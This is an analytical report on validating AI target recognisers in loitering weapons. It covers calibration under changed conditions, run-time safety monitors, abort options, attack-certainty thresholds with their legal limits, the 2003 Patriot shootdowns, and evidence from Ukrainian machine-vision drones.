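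The validity envelope must therefore state the expected mix of targets and other vehicles. With these error rates, at least 90% of flags will be right only if there is at least one target for every five other vehicles. The example recogniser's condition list allows up to 60 civilian vehicles in Box K but sets no minimum number of targets. If the targets had left overnight, every flag would be wrong. With three targets and 60 civilian vehicles, a recogniser with these rates would average 2.7 correct flags and 1.2 wrong ones, so 69% would be right.

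The limit on civilian vehicles is still necessary, because an area with 600 targets and 3,000 civilian vehicles would meet the 90% standard but produce 60 wrong flags.

### What the remedies need in the field

| Remedy | What the unit needs | Helps when vehicles look different | Helps when the mix changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration on labelled local images | images of known targets and other vehicles | yes | yes |
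| Separate calibration for each condition | a reliable reading of the current condition | only in conditions already covered | no |
| Correction from unlabelled local images | recent images of the area | sometimes | sometimes |
| Conversion for a new mix | an estimate of how many targets and others are present | no | yes |
| Ensemble | more computing power and memory on the weapon | partly | no |
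| Wider uncertainty for unfamiliar images | a modified model | if the monitor can detect the difference | no |

Recalibration on labelled local data is the most dependable remedy. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new source restored the coverage guarantee. A hospital can obtain that many diagnosed images, but a military unit that moves to a new area will rarely have many labelled images of enemy vehicles there, and hardly any under a new type of net, even though it can film its own vehicles and the local tractors.

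Engineers can do some of this work before deployment. Taylor (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, set a separate score threshold for each kind of weather so that a detector of road objects would miss no more than 20% of them. In one set of traffic images, these thresholds met the limit in every kind of weather, whereas a single threshold failed in fog. But they also produced an unpredictable number of false alarms, from 1.6 to 117 per image across two image sets. In a weapon, thresholds set this way could be disastrous, because a false alarm could lead to a strike on something that isn't a target.

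Unlabelled images are much easier to collect, for example with a reconnaissance drone. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) describes methods that give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new images. These methods have no relevant cases to reweight if no calibration case shows a net. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses the model's own answers as provisional labels and randomises some of them when the model is uncertain. On handwritten digits and small photographs, this recovered some of the lost coverage but produced larger sets. This method would not help much with an excavator that the recogniser confidently labels as a target.

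Ensembles need no local data. Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit, but five networks need about five times the computing power and memory of one, which a small munition may not have. *Classifier Ensemble for Efficient Uncertainty Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reduces both by attaching several classifiers to one shared network, though these classifiers probably make more of the same errors than separate networks would. Engineers must calibrate the ensemble as a whole, because averaging well-calibrated members produces scores that are too low, according to *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021).

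Other methods lower a model's confidence when an image is unfamiliar. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) combines standard corrections with a measure of how common the image's features are. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) trains networks to give a range of probabilities instead of a single one. These methods have the same weakness as input monitors, because a vehicle that resembles the training data keeps its high score.

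For the example recogniser, the easiest useful step is to convert the scores for the expected mix, which takes one subtraction and a count from the drone crew. An ensemble is worth adding if the weapon can carry the extra hardware. Neither step calibrates the scores over snow, so until testers have labelled images taken over snow, operators should use a score only to decide which box to examine first.

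## What the weapon does when it leaves its tested conditions

An automated car that cannot continue its trip should reach a *minimal risk condition*, which SAE describes as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash (quoted in Brettin, Salem and colleagues, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, 2026). Reaching that condition can itself be dangerous. Several of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it, and they found this unsafe under their assumptions.

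Engagement inhibition, an automatic block on firing or continuing an attack, removes the immediate danger to whatever the weapon was about to hit. But a loitering weapon cannot stop in the air. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), the nearest equivalent to stopping for a fixed-wing aircraft is a circle that it can safely keep flying. The weapon will eventually run out of fuel and come down with its warhead, so someone still has to decide where it ends up.

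Brettin and colleagues describe a related problem with automated cars. A car reaches roadworks outside its ODD, and a remote operator guides it through. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can no longer steer, and the car's software is outside the conditions in which it can stop safely. They propose allowing remote operation only where a dedicated system on the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition without help. By the same rule, a commander who waives the rain limit for a search should send the weapon only where it can withdraw without relying on the recogniser or the data link.

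### Responses in order of severity

A weapon that leaves its tested conditions can switch to a degraded mode, a reduced way of working, or end its mission.

| Response | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Search and report, but do not attack | fuel, data link | staff act on reports made in untested conditions |
| Ask the operator | data link, clear picture, time | jamming, or fog that blinds the operator too |
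| Use a simpler validated method | tests of that method in the current conditions | it has the same weakness as the recogniser |
| Loiter or return | fuel, navigation, a way to land | fuel runs out, or a live warhead lands among friendly troops |
| Divert to a safe point | fuel, navigation, an empty place chosen before launch | people have moved there |
| Disarm or self-destruct | a working fuze | a live warhead remains, or fragments hit people below |

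Searching without attacking is usually the best first response because it is easy to reverse. If the cause is a passing shower, the weapon loses only some time. Directive 3000.09 also allows the weapon to ask the operator instead of ending the engagement, but a weapon that has lost its link will get no answer, so its software must treat silence as a refusal.

A simpler method might be to home on the spot from a laser that a soldier points at the vehicle. The soldier then recognises the vehicle, so snow on the ground matters much less, although fog can scatter the beam. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (Weyns and Andersson, 2023) describes a system that can switch between configurations, with a separate part of the ODD for each one. The laser method therefore needs its own trials. An older version of the recogniser would be a poor fallback,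 because its makers probably trained it on many of the same images.

Returning takes more fuel than planners may expect. If the recovery point is 20 km away and the weapon cruises at 30 m/s, the flight takes 11 minutes in still air and 17 minutes against a 10 m/s headwind. A weapon that detects fog with 12 minutes of fuel left can't get back against that wind, so planners also need a safe point close to the search area, such as a flooded quarry that the drone crew can watch.

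Destroying the weapon in the air is safest over empty fields. Over a farmstead, it may be better to switch off the fuze and let the weapon fall, although this leaves explosive on the ground and perhaps an intact recogniser for the enemy to examine.

### Failure rates of munitions that make themselves harmless

For decades, armies have used mines that disarm themselves. A self-destructing mine explodes after a set time, and a self-deactivating one stops working when a part it needs, typically the battery, runs out. Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons bans mines without these features outside fenced, monitored and marked areas, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA.

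The protocol's technical annex sets numerical limits for anti-personnel mines delivered by artillery or aircraft. No more than 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than 1 in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. A mine that only just meets the first limit needs a backup that fails at most 1% of the time, assuming the two mechanisms fail independently. A loitering weapon could use a fuze that cannot fire without battery power as its backup, so that the weapon becomes less dangerous within hours even if its self-destruct mechanism fails.

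The rate at which self-destructing mines fail to destroy themselves is disputed. *Lessons Learned Using Landmines in War with Iraq*, by the US watchdog group POGO, gives a reported rate of 0.01%, which would mean about 12 failures among the 118,000 such mines that US forces used in the 1991 Gulf War. It also cites government studies that found rates of 7% and over 10% for one type of anti-tank mine. A 7% rate across all 118,000 mines would mean more than 8,000 failures. The Department of Defense (2004) objected that a draft report by congressional auditors had confused mines with unexploded submunitions, the bomblets that a rocket or shell scatters, and so implied too high a failure rate for mines. The distinction is sound, because a bomblet that fails to explode on impact has a different fault from a mine that fails to destroy itself.

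GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993) reports a dud rate of 23% for some bomblet rockets, but the testers had cooled them to −25°F (−32°C) first, and the Army had not repeated the test at temperatures like those of the war. A disarming mechanism therefore needs a validity envelope too. By the 3/n rule, supporting a failure rate below 1% takes 300 disarmings without a failure, carried out in the heat, cold and damp where units will use the weapon.

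### A simple monitor that can overrule the recogniser

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a hard turn over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

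The system is an example of *run-time assurance*, in which a simple component that engineers can verify watches a complex one that they cannot, and takes over when necessary. Here the complex component was a human pilot, but it could equally be a neural network. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269, offers this as an alternative to proving during design that the complex part is safe. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, who helped to draft it, describe four verified parts:

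- An input manager checks incoming data for consistency.
- A safety monitor looks for misbehaviour.
- A recovery function produces a safe action.
- A switch passes control to the recovery function when the monitor calls for it.

On the example weapon, the input manager could detect jamming by comparing the satellite position with readings from the weapon's motion sensors. The safety monitor would compare the vehicle's estimated position with the boundary of Box K. If the vehicle were outside the box, the switch would disconnect the recogniser from the flight controls, and the recovery function would break off the dive and climb back to circling.

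This arrangement has a large practical advantage for learned models. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers need not verify the monitor again when they change the component it watches, so a boundary check stays valid after developers retrain the recogniser. Retraining does invalidate an input monitor that measures distances between the recogniser's own features, because it changes those features.

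Nagarajan and colleagues also describe a strict rule that allows a system to operate only at points where a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the system safe. Simple instruments cannot check most of the recogniser's eighteen conditions, so the rule would forbid attacks unless a person monitored those conditions.

An uncrewed weapon should block attacks unless its monitor keeps confirming that the weapon is within its limits. The F-16's system works the other way, and must not intervene if a subsystem it depends on has failed. That is sensible with a pilot aboard, because the pilot keeps flying. On an uncrewed weapon, a monitor that did nothing when it failed would let attacks go ahead on the recogniser's output without any check. Blocking by default could let an enemy who can jam the monitor's inputs stop every attack, but otherwise the same jamming would remove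 the safeguard.

### Why the monitor has to act early

A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not crashed yet, but no driver could stop it in time. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to distinguish states that currently satisfy a limit from the smaller set of *safe* states, from which the system can keep satisfying it. A monitor has to act while the system is still in a safe state.

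As an invented example, suppose the weapon dives at 50 m/s and an angle of 45 degrees, losing about 35 m of height each second. Pulling out takes 40 m, and the monitor and controls need one second to react. The weapon can therefore pull out only if the alarm comes at a height of at least 75 m, about two seconds before impact. If the alarm comes later, the weapon can only disable its fuze or steer for a nearby patch of empty ground.

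An operator needs more time than an automatic abort does. If the picture and the reply together take one second to travel, and the operator takes five seconds to understand the problem and decide, the alarm must come at least eight seconds before impact. In a 20-second dive from a range of 1 km, an alarm five seconds before impact leaves time for an automatic abort but not for the operator to decide. Requesting a decision anyway would mainly shift the blame to the operator. If the alarm comes within the last eight seconds, the weapon should therefore abort automatically.

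Some current loitering weapons let an operator cancel a dive. AeroVironment advertises a "wave-off" function on its Switchblade, and Israel Aerospace Industries says its Harop can break off an attack and return to circling. Such a function works only if the link is working and the operator notices the problem in time. A buyer should ask how late in the dive the function still works and how often it failed in trials.

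The monitor also needs a gap between the reading that stops attacks and the reading that allows them again. The example order sets a limit of 1.5 mm/h of rain on the unit's radar. If the reading wavers between 1.4 and 1.6, a single limit would block and release attacks every minute, which engineers call *chatter*, and a crew could easily lose track of whether the weapon was able to attack. The usual fix, *hysteresis*, uses two limits. The weapon could stop attacking above 1.5 mm/h and resume only after ten minutes below 1 mm/h. A *latched* monitor keeps the block until a separate condition is met, such as an operator confirming that an excavator has left the field.

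In a dive, the weapon should act on the first alarm instead of waiting for several. Acting early loses little, because the weapon can climb and look again.

False alarms matter because they affect whether people keep a safeguard switched on. The designers of the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should intervene only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid the ground. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot thought a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. A weapon's crew may also try to bypass a safeguard that keeps blocking attacks on valid targets. The weapon should record every blocked attack so that testers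 can identify the unnecessary ones.

### How sure the weapon should be before it attacks

A simple calculation shows how the cost of each mistake affects the level of certainty a weapon needs. Let p be the probability that the object is a valid target, H the harm of attacking the wrong object, and B the loss from missing a real target. Attacking has an expected cost of (1 − p)H, and holding back has an expected cost of pB. Attacking is better only if:

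pB > (1 − p)H, which gives p > H / (H + B)

If a wrong attack is 50 times as bad as a missed vehicle, then H = 50 and B = 1, and the threshold is 50/51, or 98%. At that level, 51 attacks would include 50 correct ones and one mistake, and the mistake would cancel the value of the other 50.

A defensive weapon can have a much lower threshold for firing. If an incoming missile would kill as many people as a wrong shot, the harm from not firing is also 50, and the threshold falls to 50/100, or 50%. The same score from the same recogniser could then be too low to justify attacking a parked vehicle but high enough to justify shooting at an incoming missile.

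These thresholds apply to probabilities, not raw scores. In untested conditions, nobody knows which score corresponds to a 98% probability, so the formula cannot justify an attack there.

A third option is to refer the decision to the operator. Suppose the operator always answers correctly and the delay adds a loss of 0.1 on the same scale. With H = 50 and B = 1, the expected loss from holding back exceeds 0.1 when p is above 10%, and the expected loss from attacking exceeds 0.1 when p is below 99.8%. The weapon should therefore refer the decision whenever p lies between 10% and 99.8%, which includes nearly every doubtful case. This is a good argument for keeping an operator involved whenever time and the data link permit. However, operators also make mistakes, and they will soon become inattentive if the weapon refers every warm object to them.

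### Where the law limits the calculation

The formula allows a large enough benefit to outweigh harm to civilians. With H = 50 and a very valuable target, say B = 500, the threshold drops to 9%, and the weapon would attack an object that was probably not the target.

Under the law of armed conflict, assigning a higher value to a target does not exempt a commander from the duties to verify the target and to cancel an unlawful attack. Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a person is a civilian.

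The law requires attackers to weigh the civilian harm they expect against the military advantage they anticipate, but this test covers only incidental harm from an attack on a military objective. It does not make an object that is probably a tractor a lawful target. Commanders can therefore use the calculation to demand more certainty than the law requires, but not less. Time pressure affects which checks are feasible, so a crew facing an incoming missile may lawfully do fewer of them than a crew hunting parked vehicles. A threshold of 50% does not excuse a crew from a check it has time to make.

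### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew. Patriot used classification rules that engineers wrote by hand, not a learned model, but the case shows what can happen when a weapon operates in conditions its rules were not designed for.

On 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar signals. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the classification criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world. The Tornado's descent met these criteria, which the inquiry board thought should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

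Several other safeguards failed at the same time. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about. The battery lacked the codes for one identification mode. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. They had about one minute to decide, and FlightGlobal reports that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks. They followed their rules of engagement, and DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news report, says that investigators found no negligence.

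A delay might have prevented the shot. The Ministry of Defence found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew had learned in training to engage early and trust the system. Against a real missile, waiting could have killed them, so a defensive weapon can't simply adopt the long delays that suit a search for parked vehicles.

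The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's operating philosophy and software a poor match for the war. Patriot's largely automatic mode suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq its units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Even if the system recognised every missile, mistaking one sortie in 4,556 for a missile would have produced as many false targets as real ones. This is a more extreme form of the harvest traffic problem described earlier.

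In the US Army study *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) counts 11 engagements by American units, of which nine hit missiles and two hit friendly aircraft. That 82% success rate would have passed a 50% threshold, but the Army considered the error rate unacceptable. Results also differed by target class. Nine of the ten targets identified as ballistic missiles were correctly identified, but the only target identified as an anti-radiation missile was a friendly Tornado jet. Although one case can't establish an error rate, it doesn't support automatic fire against that class.

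Hawley found that a series of earlier operational tests had shown the Army that the system misclassified tracks, but that this information did not reach operator training or tactics. The crews had nothing equivalent to a list of the conditions in which the system tended to fail.

After the first shootdown, the Army kept launchers on standby, a form of engagement inhibition, until a misunderstood order to make them ready led to the second shootdown. Hawley (2017) adds in *Patriot Wars* that the supposed ballistic missile was a false track caused by electromagnetic interference. The interceptor flew towards it, switched on its own seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The inhibition was poorly designed because lifting it also fired the weapon. A loitering weapon should need separate commands to lift the inhibition and to attack.

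The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, since ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction caused no deaths in that war, but it might have caused many against an enemy with missiles left to fire.

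## Choosing how wide the limits should be

An approval for the example recogniser could confine attacks to the conditions that testers have covered, or it could let commanders attack outside those conditions and accept the uncertainty. Narrow limits can keep a unit from using the weapon to stop an enemy advance, a harm that error tables don't include, while wide limits expose people to errors that nobody has counted.

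### The case for wide limits

In *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (The New York Times, 2025), Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's first deputy prime minister, argues that Ukraine must quickly field AI-powered drones in large numbers or risk defeat. On this view, every extra month of testing leads to more soldiers' deaths, a concern Hegseth also expresses in his counter-drone memo.

A weapon barred from use in bad weather may also be unavailable when a unit most needs it. Axe reports in *The Russians Attacked Under Fog* that Russian commanders wait each winter for fog to hide their ground forces from drones. In the winter of 2025 to 2026, fog helped them move mechanised forces into Pokrovsk.

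A limit on the recogniser, however, rules out only one tool. The unit loses that tool's advantage over the next best one, which may be small if artillery or a missile crew is nearby, but some units have neither. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 report for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes replacing soldiers with machines as an existential necessity for Ukraine, because Russia has so many more troops. But allowing a drone to fly in fog doesn't help if its camera can't see through it. In Axe's account, Ukraine prepared for the fog of November 2026 with a different drone that could see through fog.

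People also misidentify targets, especially when they are tired or the weather is bad. Yuriy Ignat, a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman, says in UA.News' *Fog Complicates Air Defense Operations, but Also Hinders Russian Drones* that most systems for intercepting drones depend on an operator's eyes or on cameras, and fog hampers both. If a recogniser makes fewer mistakes than a tired gunner, banning it could lead to more wrongful deaths.

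This argument is sound, but it depends on error rates for both people and the recogniser in the same fog or snow, and public figures for either are scarce. The recogniser's mistakes are also more likely to be repeated, because every weapon with the same software is likely to mistake the same excavator for a tank, while a second gunner may not repeat the first gunner's mistake.

### The case for narrow limits

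Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They warn that such failures can go undetected, partly because people trust the output too much. A commander who uses such a model over snow has no error rate for those conditions from which to estimate civilian harm, and so must partly guess who will be killed when deciding whether to launch. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons is based on a similar concern.

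Supporters of wide limits can reply that peacetime trials are also a guess about war. Some of their evidence comes from Schraagen, who favours human control. He quotes another scholar, Lindsay, who argues that AI depends on large amounts of data and stable collective judgments, and that war destroys both. If so, an army can learn some things only by fighting. Bondar says in Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* (2025) that Ukrainians are more willing to experiment than the West's cautious bureaucracies.

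That reply suits a country already under attack, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that governments that need combat to test their weapons may seek out conflicts. Peacetime trials can also show that the recogniser fails even without an enemy, although they cannot show that it will work in war.

Another argument for narrow limits is discipline, since a snow limit protects nobody if commanders waive it whenever it would apply. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* reports that Ukrainian soldiers will decide for themselves when to use automatic guidance on a mission. The best argument for allowing exceptions is that crews tend to bypass a rule that has none. Written waivers are a reasonable compromise if senior officers review them afterwards and order either new trials or a firmer ban when commanders waive a limit every week.

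Peter Asaro, vice chair of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, would accept neither policy. He told The New York Times that autonomous target selection is "a moral line that should not be crossed". Better trials cannot address his objection because it applies even inside a perfectly tested envelope.

### How often the recogniser is available

The cost of narrow limits is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that in some region visibility is within its limit 85% of the time, rain 95% and snow cover 75%, that 60% of the area is suitable farmland, and that the weapon can achieve a permitted range and angle on 80% of approaches. If these conditions are independent, all five hold together in this share of cases:

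0.85 × 0.95 × 0.75 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.29

Each limit looks reasonable alone, but together they rule out 71% of cases. The true share ruled out would be higher, because the calculation leaves out nets, decoys, look-alikes and most of the other conditions on the list.

Removing one limit divides the product by that limit's share. The table gives the product that would result if trials showed that the recogniser worked whether or not the condition held.

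| Condition | Share of cases in which it holds | Availability without this limit | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain | 60% | 48% | 19.4 |
| Snow cover | 75% | 39% | 9.7 |
| Range and angle | 80% | 36% | 7.3 |
| Visibility | 85% | 34% | 5.1 |
| Rain | 95% | 31% | 1.5 |

Other terrain offers the largest gain, 19.4 points, but it includes woods, villages, towns and hills. If each needs its own set of trials, the gain averages just under 5 points per set, compared with 9.7 for one set over snow. Planners may be able to improve range and angle more easily by changing the flight path.

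The ministry should also consider how likely the recogniser is to pass each set of trials. If it has a 60% chance of passing the snow trials and a 10% chance of passing the fog trials, the expected gains are 5.8 points for snow and 0.5 for fog. On these invented figures, the ministry should pay for the snow trials first.

### When bad weather comes together

Real weather conditions are not independent of one another. If fog and rain tend to come on days when snow is on the ground, the bad hours overlap and more good hours remain. In the table below, each condition keeps the same share but the overlap changes.

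| Overlap of fog, rain and snow cover | Hours with acceptable weather | Availability | Availability after validating snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 55% | 26% | 38% |
| They are independent | 61% | 29% | 39% |
| Rain falls only in fog, and fog forms only over snow | 75% | 36% | 41% |

Overlap between snow and fog raises availability but reduces what the snow trials add, from 12 points in the top row to about 5 in the bottom row, where many snowy hours are also foggy. In the bottom row, trials in fog alone would add nothing, because snow would still rule out every foggy hour. To gain the foggy hours, testers would have to fly in fog over snow.

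A yearly average also hides long absences. If snow lies for three months without a break, the recogniser is available 39% of the time for nine months and never for the other three. The average is still 29%, but a brigade fighting in January cannot use the weapon. Snow trials must wait for snow, so a ministry that notices the gap in April may lose most of a year. The average also hides differences in terrain, since availability is 48% for a unit surrounded by farmland and zero for one in a city.

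An enemy also chooses when to move. If half of its movements are in fog, visibility is within the limit only half the times the unit needs the weapon, and the product falls from 29% to 17%. Planners should therefore weight each hour by how likely they are to need the weapon, although those weights will be rough.

### Machine-vision drones in Ukraine

Machine vision on small weapons has been used in combat most in Ukraine. On most of these drones, a pilot chooses a target on a screen, and software then follows that part of the picture and steers the final approach, even if jamming cuts the radio link. The New York Times reports that one maker, NORDA Dynamics, extended the range of its guidance module from 400 m to 2,000 m by summer 2025 and had supplied more than 50,000 modules by the end of that year. According to Trench Art, the technology spread to short-range drones in 2025 and to longer-range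 fixed-wing drones in 2026.

The best-known estimate comes from Bondar, who reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of attacks from about 10–20% to 70–80%. CSIS summarises this as three to four times more likely to succeed, but that ratio holds only if the starting rate was 20%. From 10%, the rise would be at least sevenfold. Bondar also gives skilled pilots a success rate of 30–50%, and compared with them the gain is roughly twofold. The evidence comes from interviews with officers and manufacturers, and the report doesn't give the weather, target type or number of flights behind the figures. An attack counted as a success if it hit within a "reasonable radius"; it didn't have to hit a chosen part of a vehicle.

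Other high figures have similar weaknesses. DroneXL (2026) quotes a sales pamphlet that claims over 70% direct hits for the Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by former Google head Eric Schmidt. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* cites a Russian Telegram channel that analyses Ukrainian drones and puts the success rate of another model, the Hornet, above 80%. The basis of the channel's estimate is unclear, and although a Russian source has little reason to advertise a Ukrainian weapon, it may want to explain Russian losses.

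Some users are less impressed. A captain in Ukraine's 13th Khartia Brigade and other technicians told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. A pilot in the 110th Brigade told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting his unit had tested was "raw, unfinished tech" and handled vehicles on uneven ground badly. These accounts are a few people's opinions rather than measurements, but they are compatible with Bondar's figures if the software mainly helps average pilots, or any pilot who faces heavy jamming.

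Conditions explain some of the difference. When NORDA demonstrated its module to the newspaper, the drone repeatedly caught a moving car in daylight. The car was slow and alone, with no branches or power lines in the way. Bondar lists fog, rain, snow, darkness and dense towns among the conditions that reduce recognition. She puts the recognition range at 1 km on average in combat and up to 2 km in the best conditions.

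The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes a 2026 government trial that used the same scenario for every maker. Each drone flew 2 km, locked onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 m and attacked without further help from the pilot. Each of seven companies had up to three attempts and needed two hits, and six passed. This is better evidence than a brochure, but a drone that hits half the time would pass half the time. Even three hits in three attempts would show, with 95% confidence, only that the hit rate is above 37%. The ministry does not state the weather or mention any look-alikes. It also says that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of the year, but it gives no starting number, and the increase shows growing use rather than accuracy.

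These figures show how often a drone reached a target, which in most cases a person had already chosen. They don't measure how well a drone can tell a tank from an excavator, which is what the example recogniser needs to do. A drone can hit 80% of the vehicles that pilots select and still be poor at this.

### What Project Agincourt could validate

The Pentagon wants results like these to guide its purchases. In September 2026 Hegseth launched Project Agincourt to speed up the use of autonomous weapons and build the new Autonomous Warfare Command. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, set out their approach in a letter of 19 October. MeriTalk reports that the department will use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to expand and which to cut. West and Strasiser also promise that the department will not declare systems ready "on paper", and that each theatre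 will build its own mix of systems.

Ukraine's defence ministry already does something similar. It gives 80% of resources to systems that battlefield data show to be effective and 20% to new technology, according to Ukrinform's *New-generation Ukrainian FPV drones tested at proving ground*.

Combat can expose a condition that designers left out. Bondar gives the example of Skydio's X2 drone, which was built to American requirements from the early 2010s and used fixed radio frequencies. Those frequencies had been adequate in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the drone failed against Russian jamming in 2022. Skydio's staff then made over 30 visits to Ukraine while the company developed a replacement.

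| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | which system does best in one shared scenario | error rates elsewhere, and whether the winner was lucky |
| Exercise | misses and wrong reports, if organisers include known look-alikes | the response to a real enemy's deception |
| Combat | failures under jamming, nets and decoys | what the weapon missed, and often what it hit |

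Exercises are the most useful of these sources for a validity envelope, because the organisers know what every vehicle is and can record the weather on each pass. But one of the risks Simmons-Edler and colleagues list for these weapons is that they may perform differently in combat than in exercises.

More combat flights cannot make up for attacks whose outcomes are unknown. Suppose a unit makes 100 attacks, and later footage shows what the weapon hit in 60 of them, one of which struck a civilian vehicle. The share of wrong attacks could be anywhere from 1% to 41%, depending on the other 40. The New York Times describes one attack in which a Bumblebee drone hit a warehouse wall and it was unclear whether anyone inside was harmed. Crews also choose when to launch. If they fly mainly on clear days, 1,000 successful flights provide little evidence of how the weapon performs in snow.

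Much will depend on how the Pentagon measures success. Vincent quotes a memo of 30 November that includes "winning the cost exchange" in the new command's mission, meaning that cheap weapons should destroy expensive ones. A recogniser could score very well on that measure and still attack tractors, because the measure leaves out tractors destroyed by mistake. The project would need to record mistaken attacks separately, along with the conditions of each.

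Results also go out of date. Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* reports that the FP-1, a long-range Ukrainian drone, may be becoming more effective again after a long, steep decline. An average over its whole service would hide both changes. Sharing results between countries is harder still, and the Australian Army Research Centre describes international learning from drone warfare as largely unstructured and fragmented.

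### Several narrow models

Engineers can build several recognisers, each with its own envelope, instead of making one work everywhere. Bondar says that Ukrainian developers started with the idea of one huge platform, then turned to small models, which are cheaper and easier to update. They also build datasets for particular sectors of the front because conditions vary so much along it.

For the example weapon, one model could cover bare farmland and another snow. Retraining the snow model would then leave the farmland trials valid. Each model would still need its own trials, and someone or something would have to choose between them. Suppose each model wrongly reports 1% of civilian machines in its own conditions and 10% in the other's. If the choice is right 95% of the time, the overall rate is:

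0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%

Keeping the rate below 1.1% requires choosing the right model about 99% of the time. An officer looking at a snow-covered field can probably do that, but half-melted snow is outside both models' limits, so the weapon should not attack there.

tportal's *Ukrajinci opet pokazali da su maheri* describes a camera upgrade by the company Ukrspecsystems that replaces one automatic setting with separate modes for even light, shadow, dusk and fog. The company claims the pictures are clearer for people, but a recogniser would need new trials in each mode.

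### Fast retesting on the spot

A unit that moves to a new area could test the recogniser there before using it. Adaptation can be fast. Bondar reports that the makers of Zvook, Ukraine's acoustic sensor network, need about a week to collect enough sound to train it on a new type of drone, and then update every sensor remotely.

A week of collection yields less than a week of testing, and the small number of passes limits what a quick local check can show. Sixty passes over different local machines without a wrong report give an upper bound of about 5% on the error rate, far above the permitted 1%. The same 60 passes would almost certainly reveal a model that was wrong 20% of the time. A quick check can therefore justify withdrawing permission, but it is rarely enough to grant it. Five units on similar land could pool their results and reach 300 passes.

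### Operator confirmation outside the envelope

A person can sometimes identify a vehicle in conditions that confuse the software. In clear air, an operator may easily recognise a tank against snow even though no trial has tested the recogniser in those conditions. In fog, the operator has the same poor picture as the software, so the operator's confirmation adds little.

In rain of 2 to 4 mm/h, the recogniser wrongly reported 7.5% of machines in the invented trials. If an operator caught nine in ten of those errors, 0.75% would remain, which meets the limit. But there were few trials, and the upper bound on the error rate is 18%, which would leave 1.8% and exceed the limit. The calculation also assumes that the operator spots the recogniser's errors at least as well as other errors, which is doubtful for a heated decoy or a blurred excavator.

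Confirmation also needs a radio link, and jamming, which can cut that link, is a main reason for using automatic guidance. Ukrainian crews partly avoid this problem by choosing the target before the link fails. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, an expert recommends a looser form of control, in which the operator guides the drone to the target area and the drone then searches alone. He warns that errors on a long autonomous flight could endanger civilians or friendly forces. His method limits where the drone searches but still leaves the choice of target to the recogniser.

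### Places with few civilians

In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that we can rarely tell from a system alone whether its use is permissible, and that context and limits on use usually matter far more. Ship-defence guns support this view. Schraagen notes, following Scharre, that navies have used these guns very narrowly, as a last resort and against objects rather than people, and that the crew can physically disable them. The guns are still useful within these limits because the threat comes to the ship.

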